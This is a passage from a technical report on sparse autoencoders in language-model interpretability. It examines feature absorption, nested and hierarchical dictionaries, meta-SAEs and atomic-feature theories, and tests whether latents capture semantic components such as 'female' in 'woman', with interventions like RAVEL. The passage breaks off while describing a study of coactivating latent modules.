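Suppose the vector for "woman" is *f* + *w*, where *f* is the direction for female, shared with other female words, and *w* is everything specific to "woman". The two vectors are perpendicular, and each has length one.

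The obvious solution has two latents. The female latent responds to *f* and adds *f* to the reconstruction, and the "woman" latent responds to *w* and adds *w*. Both have an activation of 1 on "woman", so the penalty is 2.

But "woman" always comes with female, so the "woman" latent can do both jobs. Its column can point along *f* + *w*, and an activation of √2, about 1.41, then rebuilds the whole vector. The female latent now has to be silent on "woman", because otherwise it would add *f* a second time. The encoder can arrange this by reading the vector along *f* − *w* instead of *f*. On "woman" the reading is

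(*f* − *w*)·(*f* + *w*) = 1 − 1 = 0

while on other female words it's still 1.

| Solution | Female latent on "woman" | "Woman" latent on "woman" | Penalty on "woman" | Penalty for female on other female words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Merged | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

In a text with 4 occurrences of "woman" and 16 of other female words, the separate solution has a penalty of 4 × 2 + 16 = 24, ignoring what is specific to those other words. The merged solution has a penalty of 4 × 1.41 + 16, or about 21.7. Both rebuild *f* and *w* perfectly, so training favours the merged solution because its penalty is lower.

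Chanin and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let *p* be the proportion of tokens that have both the general and the specific property, and *q* the proportion that have only the general one. If the specific latent takes over a fraction *δ* of the general direction, the average penalty is

*p*(2 − *δ*) + *q*

which falls steadily as *δ* goes from 0 to 1. Their proof lets the merged column grow longer than one, so the penalty on a word like "woman" falls all the way to 1. With columns of length one it falls only to 1.41, but the conclusion is the same. The saving is proportional to *p*, so the most frequent words should be the most likely to escape the general latent. That is unfortunate for anyone who begins with "woman", "girl" and "mother" because they are common.

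The model may therefore have the component even when the female latent is inactive on "woman". In the example, the vector for "woman" contains *f* by construction, but the female latent is still zero.

Absorption can also be partial. Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial vectors whose true directions they knew. When they let the strength of the general property vary, its latent no longer always switched off completely when the specific property was also present. At full strength the latent activated at 0.22, compared with 1.00 when the general property occurred alone. At a strength of 0.90 it activated at 0.12, and at 0.75 it did not activate. A latent for female may therefore activate only weakly on "woman" even if the model represents the word as fully female.

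In another of these experiments, the specific property occurred with the general one only 95% of the time and alone in the remaining 5%. The general latent's activation still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were present. An SAE can therefore absorb "female" into the latent for any word that usually refers to women, whether or not "female" is part of the word's meaning. Katz and Fodor's theory requires a sharp distinction between these two cases, but the SAE's loss does not provide one.

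### Evidence from first letters and from "Lily"

To show absorption in a real model, researchers need a property that every word clearly has or lacks. Chanin and colleagues chose first letters. The word "short" implies "starts with S" just as "woman" implies "female".

"A is for Absorption" tested Gemma-2-2B with prompts that asked for the first letter of a word, after a few examples with answers. It trained linear probes to identify the letter from the vectors at the word's position, then looked for SAE latents that did the same. In an SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 appeared to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it.

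A different latent, 1085, fired on "short" and its variants. The cosine between its column and the probe's direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But on "short" it was about five times as active as 6510 usually is, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than switching off any other latent. This effect was no longer significant when the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent before switching it off, so the model was using the part of the latent that encodes the letter.

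They measured how often this happens. For each letter, they collected the words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's latents. They counted a word as a case of absorption when one latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and that latent's column had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the probe classified correctly.

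Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and a few trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Larger dictionaries and sparser activations both made it more common, and no choice of size or sparsity removed it.

The true absorption rate is probably higher, because the measure misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the general latent fires weakly. The measure also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model will answer, so changes at the word's own position have little effect. Chanin left the absorption score out of his 2026 audit because it diagnoses one fault rather than overall quality, so the audit doesn't estimate how noisy the score is.

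Bussmann and colleagues found an example much closer to the question about "woman". They trained SAEs with between 30 and 10,000 latents on a four-layer transformer that had learned from simple children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her" and "girl" and on names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a new latent specific to that name fired instead. Someone who had only the larger SAE might conclude that the model doesn't treat "Lily" as a female name.

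The comparison is useful because it needs no probe. If a general latent in a small dictionary activates on a word, but its counterpart in a larger dictionary doesn't and a separate latent for that word appears, absorption is the likely explanation. The comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment on "short" because the researchers don't report switching the "Lily" latent off to see whether the model loses information about her sex. "Lily" is also a name, so the example concerns what the model associates with a character more than the meaning of a common noun.

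Researchers can check "woman" directly, without the SAE, by measuring the word's original vector along a direction for female. That direction should come from a probe or from difference vectors for other words. If the reading is high, they can then find which latents supply it. Each active latent contributes its activation multiplied by the dot product of its column with the female direction. Looking only at how well the columns align with the female direction could miss the latent responsible, as latent 1085 shows. However, the researcher has to name the component first, which these methods were supposed to avoid.

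### Nested dictionaries

The most direct remedy changes the loss. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each of which includes all the latents of the smaller ones. Every dictionary has to rebuild the vector without help from the latents outside it. Bussmann and colleagues add up the errors:

loss = |*x* − *x*′(*m*₁)|² + |*x* − *x*′(*m*₂)|² + … + |*x* − *x*′(*m*ₙ)|²

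where *x*′(*m*) is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents. They also add a small auxiliary term, and for Gemma-2-2B they limit the number of active latents with BatchTopK.

The earlier example shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the female latent belongs to the small dictionary and the "woman" latent only to the large one. On "woman", the small dictionary has a squared error of 1 if the female latent fires, because it rebuilds *f* and misses only *w*, and 2 if the latent doesn't fire, because it misses both. The large dictionary can rebuild the word perfectly either way. Absorption still frees one active latent for use elsewhere, but each time "woman" occurs, it now adds 1 to the loss for each nested dictionary that contains the female latent but not the "woman" latent.

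On artificial data with a known hierarchy, an ordinary SAE's general latent was inactive whenever a specific one was active, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions almost exactly. Among SAEs compared on Gemma-2-2B with an average of 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka version had much less absorption. Its columns also overlapped less, which suggests fewer merged latents such as "red triangle", but it reconstructed the vectors slightly less accurately.

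The protection depends on the order of the latents. If "woman" is frequent enough to be in the smallest dictionary with "female", every reconstruction includes both, and the penalty disappears. In one version, Bussmann and colleagues chose the dictionary sizes at random for each batch, which should help because a boundary will eventually fall between the two latents.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) raises a different problem, which is that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful latents will appear in another training run or at another sparsity level. A latent for "female" that appears in one run but not the next might be an accident of SAE training. Researchers who claim to have found a component this way should train several SAEs and report how often it recurs.

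Benchmark scores can't yet show which nested design is best. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, three times each with different random seeds. Of 34 scores, only seven separated the variants reliably, and four of those measured reconstruction. On many of the others, the best variant differed across all three seeds. The most dependable score other than reconstruction came from probes trained on a few latents across 113 datasets. A benchmark that tested whether a female latent fires on every female word would be more useful for this report's question, but none of the 34 scores measures that.

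### A hierarchy built into the dictionary

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) build a hierarchy of concepts into the SAE itself in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. They start from Park's theory that a specific concept is the sum of a general one and a remainder, so the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs.

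Their SAE has a top level of general latents, 32 of which are active at a time. Each general latent has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 sublatents, which work in a space of only four or eight dimensions. A sublatent can be active only if its general latent is, and each active general latent can use only one. The reconstruction is

*x*′ = sum over active general latents of (activation × column + contribution of its sublatent)

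A specific latent therefore can't replace the general one the way the "woman" latent did in the example, but it could still take over part of the general direction. To discourage that, the loss also includes a tenth of the squared error from using only the general latents.

The researchers trained these SAEs on a billion vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. One general latent responded to marriage, and its sublatents distinguished divorce, engagement and marriage itself. On the first-letter test, the hierarchical SAE had less absorption than an ordinary one, and its absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary got larger.

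That test used a different measure from the original one. It measured how much of the first-letter signal in the SAE's output comes from outside the single best latent, without checking whether the model uses that signal. The difference matters at layer 20, where attention has already copied the letter elsewhere. The result shows that the SAE describes the vectors more tidily, but it gives little evidence about how the model spells.

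Muchane and colleagues also looked for duplicate latents across languages. They translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight most active latents on the last token of each version. Between English and French, the hierarchical SAE shared an average of 3.8 of the eight, against 3.1 for the ordinary one. Between French and Spanish, it shared 5.1 against 4.4. Fewer duplicates should make it easier to find any component that "woman" and "femme" share. But more than half of the hierarchical SAE's strongest latents still differed between English and French. The researchers also say that some latents remain hard to interpret and that the reconstruction is far from perfect.

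Because the hierarchy is built into the SAE's design, finding one in the results is weak evidence that the model has it. An SAE that can only represent a corgi as a dog plus something else will do so whether or not the model's vector has that structure. Researchers could test this better by shuffling the words among unrelated categories, training the same SAE on their vectors, and checking whether the general latents become less coherent and the reconstruction less accurate.

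A hierarchy of this kind also suits "corgi" better than "woman". A corgi belongs under dog, but "female" and "adult" both apply to humans, horses and chickens. If "human" is a general latent with "female" and "adult" among its sublatents, only one of those two can be active on "woman". And if "horse" has its own sublatent for female, the dictionary represents female twice, which obscures the component that "woman" and "mare" might share. A general latent for female would avoid both problems, but nothing in the architecture makes that arrangement more likely.

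## Checking whether the learned features are basic

A latent that fires only on "woman" may be a compound, with directions for human, adult and female added together in its decoder column, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Researchers have to examine the column to find out, because the latent would fire on the same word whether or not it was a compound. If the columns for "woman", "girl" and "mare" all contain a direction for female, a second search, run on the columns instead of the model's vectors, might find it.

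### A dictionary of the dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ran such a search in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They use a blue square to show how sparsity favours compounds. An SAE with separate latents for colours and shapes represents the square with two active latents, while an SAE with a latent for each combination uses only one.

To split such compounds, they took an SAE with 49,152 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and trained a second SAE on its 49,152 columns. This meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them per column, so the average meta-latent helped to rebuild about 85 columns. These are some of the results, with labels that a language model wrote and the researchers shortened:

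| Latent | Its meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | science and scientists; famous people; space and astronomy; German; electricity; words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | sports activities; sports leagues; activities and actions; references to Ireland; words starting with R |
| Android (the operating system) | mobile phones; operating systems; Californian cities |

The lists mix parts of meaning with spelling and association. Sport is plausibly part of what "rugby" means, but Ireland is only associated with it. A meta-latent for female in the column for "woman" could also be just an association. Finding the same meta-latent in the column for "mare" would be much better evidence that it is part of the meaning.

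The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the columns. Four random directions would explain about 0.5% of a vector in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, though a meta-SAE trained on random columns would be a fairer baseline. The other 45% may be specific to each latent or may contain more components. The researchers also gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they described. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, where chance is 20%. But the four wrong answers were random latents, so knowing the rough topic was often enough. Each meta-latent's label also came from a summary of the latents that used it, including the one to be guessed.

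The pressure that produced the compounds also affects a meta-SAE. Suppose, as before, that a model builds the vectors for the eight test words from six perpendicular directions, and that an SAE has given each word its own latent. A meta-SAE with six meta-latents can then recover human, horse, adult, young, male and female, using three for each word. But it can rebuild the same eight columns equally well using only two meta-latents per word, if its six are adult, young and four compounds (human male, human female, horse male and horse female). In this sparser solution, "woman" and "mare" share no component for female. With eight meta-latents, the meta-SAE could copy the columns. Failing to find a shared meta-latent for female is therefore only weak evidence that the model has no such shared component, especially if the researcher has tried only one size and one level of sparsity.

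The meta-latents were close to the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size (3,072 latents). When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest column from a smaller SAE and retrained only the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Someone who already has a small SAE for the same layer could therefore probably skip the meta-SAE and write the column for "woman" as a sum of a few of the small SAE's columns.

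### Stitching a large dictionary into a small one

If larger dictionaries only recombined what smaller ones already had, the smallest would be the best place to look for components. Leask and colleagues tested this by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, which they call stitching and which is easy because an SAE's output is a sum. If reconstruction error falls, the smaller SAE lacked the latent's information, and they call the latent novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and now adds it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and it has to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

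Trying every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted the latents by the cosine between each latent's column and its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE. In GPT-2, adding latents with a cosine below 0.7 to the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error. When they compared the smallest SAE, which had 768 latents, with the next largest, which had 1,536, 657 of the larger SAE's latents fell below that threshold. Adding these 657 cut the smaller SAE's squared error by almost 10%. One of them fired on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had cosines of about 0.3. The experiment covered eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small and two for Gemma 2 2B, where the threshold was nearer 0.4. Each model had latents above and below its threshold.

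Some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the smaller SAE at once, as a "blue square" latent would be to "blue" and "square". A small dictionary may therefore have no latent for "female", and a large one may represent it only as part of compound latents. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether such a list exists, and acknowledge that they studied only two models and no very large SAEs.

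### Turning Tokyo partly into Paris

Labels show only that a decomposition looks sensible. Several of the same researchers also tested whether meta-latents could change what GPT-2 Small predicts about a city's country, continent, language and currency. Switching off the Tokyo latent and switching on the Paris latent changed all four predictions at once, as expected if each latent stands for a whole city.

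The meta-SAE rebuilt the Tokyo column from four meta-latents and the Paris column from five. The researchers removed some of Tokyo's meta-latents, added some from Paris, and restored the column to its normal length. After one edit that removed three and added one, the model gave French as Tokyo's language and the euro as its currency, but its answers for country and continent didn't change, though some of the margins were small.

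A componential analysis predicts this kind of result, but the evidence is much weaker than it looks. The researchers found the edits by trying every combination of meta-latents for the two cities. At least 128 combinations were possible, and there are only 16 ways to change or keep four facts, so a few selective edits could turn up by luck. They couldn't find an edit for every set of facts. One successful edit moved Tokyo to France using a meta-latent for words ending in "-us", and the researchers themselves found that explanation unsatisfying. They tested only three cities. They also measured only the scores for the four facts, so the edits may have changed other predictions too. A convincing test would find the meta-latents for language and currency using some cities, then use those meta-latents to edit others.

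### The case for atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the strongest recent defence of basic units in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds every vector by adding positive amounts of at most *K* directions, which they call atoms, from a fixed dictionary of *M*. They also assume that the atoms are different enough for the amounts to be recoverable. They prove that no other such dictionary can rebuild the vectors exactly with fewer active entries per input, and that a dictionary with fewer entries in total must use at least twice as many active entries for some input.

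The theorem doesn't guarantee that a list of words has a unique set of components, because it also requires every combination of *K* atoms to occur, in amounts that vary independently. A vocabulary is much less varied, since no word is both human and horse, and a static vector holds its components in fixed amounts. The eight test words, for example, can all be rebuilt using one latent per word, with one active latent instead of three. This isn't a counterexample to the theorem, because the words don't meet that requirement. If the amounts of human and female varied freely, no single latent could stand for both.

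Another theorem, which they call the recovery principle, concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an earlier version of the work, called a similar idea the stability principle. An SAE with *m* latents and the right sparsity should recover an atom if

frequency of the atom ≥ *C* × (total frequency of all atoms ranked below *m*)

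where *C* is a constant. As *m* grows, the right-hand side shrinks, so a larger SAE should keep the atoms that a smaller one found and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall with the square of the rank, quadrupling the dictionary only doubles the number of atoms that it covers. In simulations SAEs did much better than that.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts and counted two columns as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

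- About 70% of the columns in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE.
- Between 26% and 59% of columns matched across SAEs trained on different collections of text. For principal components, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the median was 1%.
- General and specific features in three hierarchies (spellings, places and species) were on average easiest to find in the two largest sizes.

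The earlier version also predicted that SAEs for different models would share features. In the largest SAEs for the two models, about 11,000 latents (roughly 8% of each dictionary) had activations that correlated at 0.7 or more across the models.

The hierarchy result bears most directly on "female". The theory predicts that a general latent that has split or absorbed its way out of a medium-sized dictionary will return in a larger one. Texts that start with "a" gave an example. The table shows how often the best latent for "a" fired on texts with three more specific beginnings:

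| Size of SAE | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the medium-sized SAE, the latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each contained some of the direction for "a". Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules. The dip disappeared when they allowed as many active latents in the smaller SAEs as in the largest, so too much sparsity may cause more of the splitting than size does. A researcher who can't find a general latent for female should therefore try a less sparse SAE as well as a larger one.

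Even where the theory guarantees that a general latent will fire on the right words, it doesn't fix what the specific latent's column contains. Suppose again that the vector for "woman" is *f* + *w*, with *f* for female and *w* for the rest. The same vector is also

2*f* + (*w* − *f*)

A dictionary can use either version, and the choice doesn't change which words its latents for female and "woman" fire on. In one version the column for "woman" contains none of *f*, and in the other it points partly away from *f*. The female latent supplies that component in both versions, so a reader who looks only at the column for "woman" would miss it. A meta-SAE is therefore useful only together with a list of all the latents that fire on the word.

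### Unique, sparse and still a whole word

Perfect reconstruction and uniqueness are also the basis of Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*. For them, a set of directions consists of atoms if a few of the directions at a time can rebuild every vector and if the directions are nearly perpendicular. They measure angles after a rescaling much like Park's whitening. If *μ* is the largest overlap between two directions and *K* the most that any vector uses, then a sparse decomposition is unique whenever

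*μ* < 1 / (2*K* − 1)

The overlaps must stay below 0.2 when three directions are active and below 0.008 when 64 are active. The stability score is the highest percentile of the overlaps and active counts at which the condition still holds.

Hu and colleagues scored three kinds of unit on the vectors for about 20,000 names of people, places and other things, across the layers of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B:

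| Unit | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 100% | 0.5% |
| Latents of ordinary SAEs | 48.8% | 68.2% |
| Their atoms | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The atoms are also latents of an SAE whose latents switch on only above a threshold. Hu and colleagues trained it on vectors for names, whereas SAEs normally learn from general text, so we would expect it to reconstruct name vectors better than other SAEs, as it does. They also found that reconstruction became nearly perfect only once the dictionary was large enough for the amount of training data.

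A dictionary with one latent per name reconstructs everything and uses only one latent at a time. With *K* = 1, uniqueness requires only that no overlap reaches 1, so any set of different directions passes. For the eight test words, the whole-word dictionary and the dictionary of six components both pass, so the criteria don't favor either one. Hu and colleagues can prove uniqueness, and they test separately whether each atom has a single meaning. Using GPT-5.2 with manual checks, they found their atoms more consistent in meaning than neurons or ordinary latents. But a latent for Einstein would also be perfectly consistent in meaning, so consistency doesn't show that a feature is basic.

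### Training against compounds

Instead of taking compounds apart afterwards, a researcher can discourage them during training. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an SAE and a meta-SAE in alternation and penalised the SAE for every column that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. The penalty on a column *d* with the reconstruction *d*′ is

*p* = exp(−|*d* − *d*′|² / *σ*²)

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and close to 0 for a poor one. The constant *σ*² sets how quickly it falls. The SAE's loss includes the average penalty times a weight.

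The main experiment used layer 20 of GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents. Compared with an SAE trained alone, the best setting had these effects:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Average correlation between the firing of two latents | 7.5% lower |
| Interpretability score | 7.6% higher (0.230 to 0.248) |
| Squared reconstruction error | 9.3% higher |
| Rise in the model's prediction loss when the SAE replaces its vectors | 3.1% instead of 2.5% |

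The interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a latent's description to tell real examples from altered ones. Guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, so both SAEs did rather poorly. Only 51.6% of the latents scored higher than their nearest counterparts in the ordinary SAE. Levinson chose the setting partly for its low correlation, which makes the correlation look better than it otherwise would, but he didn't use the interpretability score to choose it. On Gemma 2 9B, the same setting raised the score by 8.6%, though he calls this result only directional because those SAEs had not finished training.

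His examples separate word senses. A latent for "too" split into one for excess ("too hot") and one for addition ("me too"), and a latent for "cookies" split into one for baking and one for web browsers. This is useful preparation for a componential analysis, since Katz and Fodor also gave each sense its own entry. But the splits don't divide a single sense into parts, as the analysis of "woman" requires.

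The penalty may even hinder the search for shared components. If the columns for "woman", "girl" and "mother" all contain *f*, the meta-SAE will learn *f*, and the penalty will push all three columns away from it. A separate latent for female would be the best outcome, but as long as other columns still contain *f*, the meta-SAE can rebuild that latent's column perfectly with one meta-latent, so the latent gets the largest penalty. With the penalty at its strongest, latents became more correlated and the error rose by 13% to 20%. Levinson suggests that too much pressure forces directions apart even when the data share structure.

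### Four meanings of "basic"

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different uses of the word. The dictionary with one latent for each of the eight words makes the differences clear:

| Work | What makes a latent basic | One latent per word |
|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | More general directions can't rebuild its column | Fails |
| Levinson | Directions reused across the dictionary can't rebuild its column | Penalised |
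| Peng and colleagues | It belongs to the one efficient dictionary, and should recur at larger sizes | Theorem doesn't apply; common words might recur |
| Hu and colleagues | It belongs to a set that rebuilds every vector in one sparse way | Passes |

A latent can recur in every larger dictionary and still be a compound. If "Einstein" is common enough in the training text, each SAE may have a latent for him, and a meta-SAE may split every one of those latents into scientist, German and famous. So the finding that 70% of columns persist in the embedding models doesn't contradict the finding that columns in GPT-2 decompose. The stitching results don't contradict the recovery principle either, because it also predicts that larger SAEs will find features that smaller ones miss.

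Researchers still disagree about whether larger SAEs contain more compounds. Leask and colleagues expect them to, while Peng and colleagues expect compounds to break up as SAEs grow, if the sparsity is right. For two-letter beginnings such as "ab" and "ap", the typical cosine between columns fell from 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in one with 131,072, as expected if a general latent takes over the shared part. But this evidence is again about spelling, and it comes from models that represent whole texts. Size relative to the model's vectors doesn't explain the disagreement, because the GPT-2 SAE had 64 latents per dimension, while the largest in the other study had between 32 and 43.

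Training meta-SAEs on a series of SAEs that differ in size and sparsity would settle much of this. If Peng and colleagues are right, the columns should become harder to rebuild from a few shared directions once the SAE is large enough and can use enough latents at once. The same series would also show whether one meta-latent keeps appearing in the columns for "woman", "girl" and "mare" but not in those for "man", "boy" and "stallion".

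### Whether basic latents would be parts of meaning

Grindrod doubts that latents are parts of word meanings. He argues that being able to rebuild a vector from latents doesn't make them semantic, just as being able to reassemble a cut-up printed word doesn't make the strips of paper semantic. He allows that people can often say what a latent responds to, which isn't true of the strips, so his case depends on what the latents turn out to be.

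Grindrod looked first at the word "growing" near the start of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator finds himself "growing grim". In an SAE for a one-layer transformer, four latents contributed noticeably. The strongest responded to forms of "grow", and the others to the ending "-ing", to words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and to verbs involving the body. Grindrod chose this example because it was unusually tidy, but even here the first latent captures nearly all of the word's meaning and the others add little, much as "coloured" added nothing to "red".

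He also listed 25 random latents from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, five from each of five layers. Their labels include salt, roofing materials, air conditioning and pilot credentials, which are much too specific to be components of other meanings. Another 25, from a Matryoshka SAE, included some very general latents, but these were for things like forms of "to be" and mathematical notation. He adds that as dictionaries grow to millions of latents, the latents outnumber the words, and nothing then pushes an SAE to learn fundamental features.

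These samples are too small to support the conclusion. If one latent in a hundred were a component of meaning, each of the Gemma SAEs, with 16,384 latents, would have about 160 of them, enough for a substantial componential table. A random sample of 25 would still contain none 78% of the time. Drawing latents with equal probability also misrepresents how much each is used, because a component like "human" should be active on thousands of words and a latent for roofing on very few. It would be better to choose a few hundred nouns and list the latents that fire on them. The point about numbers also doesn't apply to the Gemma SAEs he sampled, since they have far fewer latents than Gemma has tokens. He also relied on automatic labels, which can hide a component. For example, the latent labelled "positive affirmations" also responded to whether a sentence was about a woman.

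Grindrod considers several replies in defense of the view that latents are parts. The most interesting is that a component such as royal may be present in "king" to a degree, which might explain why strict definitions are so hard to find. He also suggests that training on large amounts of real text could uncover components that philosophers missed by relying on reflection, and could even give an empirical basis to the distinction Quine rejected between truths of meaning and truths of fact.

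A half-strength value for "royal" in the static vector for "king" could reflect how often the word is about royalty, since the vector also covers the surname and the chess piece. Grindrod finds such a value hard to make sense of, but it need not represent a half-royal king. If this explanation is right, the value should rise in a sentence about a coronation and fall in one about chess. If it stayed at half strength in both, this reply to Grindrod would need another account of what the value measures.

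The appeal to discovery is less convincing. As absorption showed, an SAE's loss doesn't distinguish part of a word's meaning from something that usually accompanies it, such as Ireland for "rugby".

Grindrod concludes that latents are extra items in a network of similarities that also contains words, and that these items have no words of their own. He sets aside the evidence from meta-SAEs as preliminary because, he says, it concerns only two SAEs, but the stitching experiments used ten. His conclusion is also compatible with much of what a componential analysis needs, since one of these extra items could be a direction for female shared by "woman", "girl" and "mare". A change along that direction will have the same effect on the model's output whether or not we call it an extra item.

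## Changing one component and watching the others

Even if a direction for female is easy to read in the vector for "woman", the model may not use it. Or its later layers might respond only to adult and female in combination, so that changing one disturbs the other. Researchers can distinguish these cases with an intervention, in which they change one part of a vector in the middle of a run, let the remaining layers continue, and compare the answers with those from an unedited run.

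### A test for "woman"

The researcher first needs a direction *f* of length one for female, such as the average difference vector of pairs like "uncle" and "aunt" that don't appear in the test. The model then reads "The woman lowered", and the researcher takes the vector *v* at "woman" from one layer. A second run, with a male word in the same sentence, supplies a vector *u*. The edited vector is

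*v*′ = *v* + (*u*·*f* − *v*·*f*) *f*

The edited vector has the male word's value along *f* and is unchanged in every direction at right angles to *f*. If the edit works, the model continues with "his head" instead of "her head". It should give the same answers as before to prompts without pronouns about whether the woman is an adult or a child and whether she is a person or a horse.

"Man" is a poor choice for the male word because men, like women, are adult humans. Replacing the entire vector for "woman" with the one for "man" would change the pronoun and leave age and species alone, just as a clean edit would. "Colt" is better because it differs from "woman" in sex, age and species. Replacing the entire vector then changes the meaning to "young male horse", while a clean edit changes it to "man".

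Two rates describe the result, counting only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit:

success rate = (answers about sex that change to male) / (all questions about sex)

side-effect rate = (answers about age or species that change) / (all questions about age or species)

The numbers below come from an invented example with 200 questions about sex and 100 each about age and species. The combined score is the average of the success rate and the share of other answers that stay the same.

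| Edit | Sex changed | Age changed | Species changed | Success rate | Side-effect rate | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Random direction | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Whole vector from "colt" | 190 | 92 | 98 | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Female direction | 150 | 14 | 2 | 75% | 8% | 83.5% |

The first three edits show no separate component, and each scores 50%, so a combined score near 50% is a failure. The last edit does much better, but 14 of its 16 side effects concern age. Its direction may still partly encode youth, perhaps because speakers often call adult women "girls".

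Success on "woman" shows only that the model uses the direction for that word. The researcher should then edit "mare" and "filly" along the same *f*. If their pronouns change too, the model uses the same component for words about people and horses.

### Changing a city's country, continent or language

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a large test of this kind. Its main example replaces part of the vector for "Paris" with the same part of the vector for "Tokyo". If that part represents the continent, the model should now complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The Cause score is how often the edit changes the target answer as intended, and the Isolation score is how often the other answers stay correct. The overall score is the average of the two.

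The data cover 3,552 cities with six attributes each, as well as Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The researchers edited Llama2-7B at the last token of each name and reported each method's best layer. They tested the methods both on names and on prompts that were absent from training:

| Method | New names | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
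| SAE latents chosen by a linear classifier | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Directions trained to change the target | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Directions trained to change the target and leave the rest alone | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Making no edit would score 50% if the model answered every unedited question correctly, so the SAE's scores were poor. SAEs were also at a disadvantage because passing a vector through one loses whatever it fails to reconstruct. The best method found its directions by trying swaps during training and adjusting the directions until the model gave the intended answers.

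Language could be separated from continent, but even the best method could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude. All five methods that learned from labels or from the results of edits did poorly on the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the model. Separation improved in deeper layers. For country, Isolation rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

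Some of these separations are odd to expect. A city's country determines its continent, so an edit that moves Paris to Japan but leaves it in Europe describes an impossible city. "Woman" is a fairer test, because every combination of human or horse, adult or young, and male or female exists and has a word.

Recent SAEs do better, though on a different model. Chanin measured a combined score of 0.706 for a public SAE with about 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Its Cause score was 0.676, which implies an Isolation score of about 0.736. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained SAEs on whitened vectors from the same layer. One configuration had an average combined score of 0.717 across five training runs, with 0.698 for Cause and 0.736 for Isolation. Roughly three in ten edits still fail to change the intended attribute, and about a quarter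 of the other answers change when they should stay the same.

The combined score varies less between runs than its parts do. When Chanin reran the test on one SAE with different random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.001 for the combined score and 0.019 for Cause, so Isolation must have fallen by almost the same amount whenever Cause rose. With a single run per SAE, a difference of 0.004 in the combined score is enough to rank two SAEs, but their Cause scores would have to differ by at least about 0.075.

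In the one direct comparison, reducing splitting and absorption did not noticeably make latents more useful for this kind of edit, though one would expect it to. *C²R* (2026) changed SAE training in a way that reduced both problems, but the RAVEL score stayed about the same as an ordinary SAE's. A female latent that fires on every female word may therefore still work poorly for changing "woman" into "man".

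### Swapping groups of latents

If a concept depends on many latents in many layers, editing one vector is too narrow a test. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) searched mostly Gemma 2 2B for groups of latents that are active together. For each prompt, they took the five most active latents at every token in every layer. They linked latents in neighbouring layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt, then removed latents that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text. The groups that remained linked are the modules.

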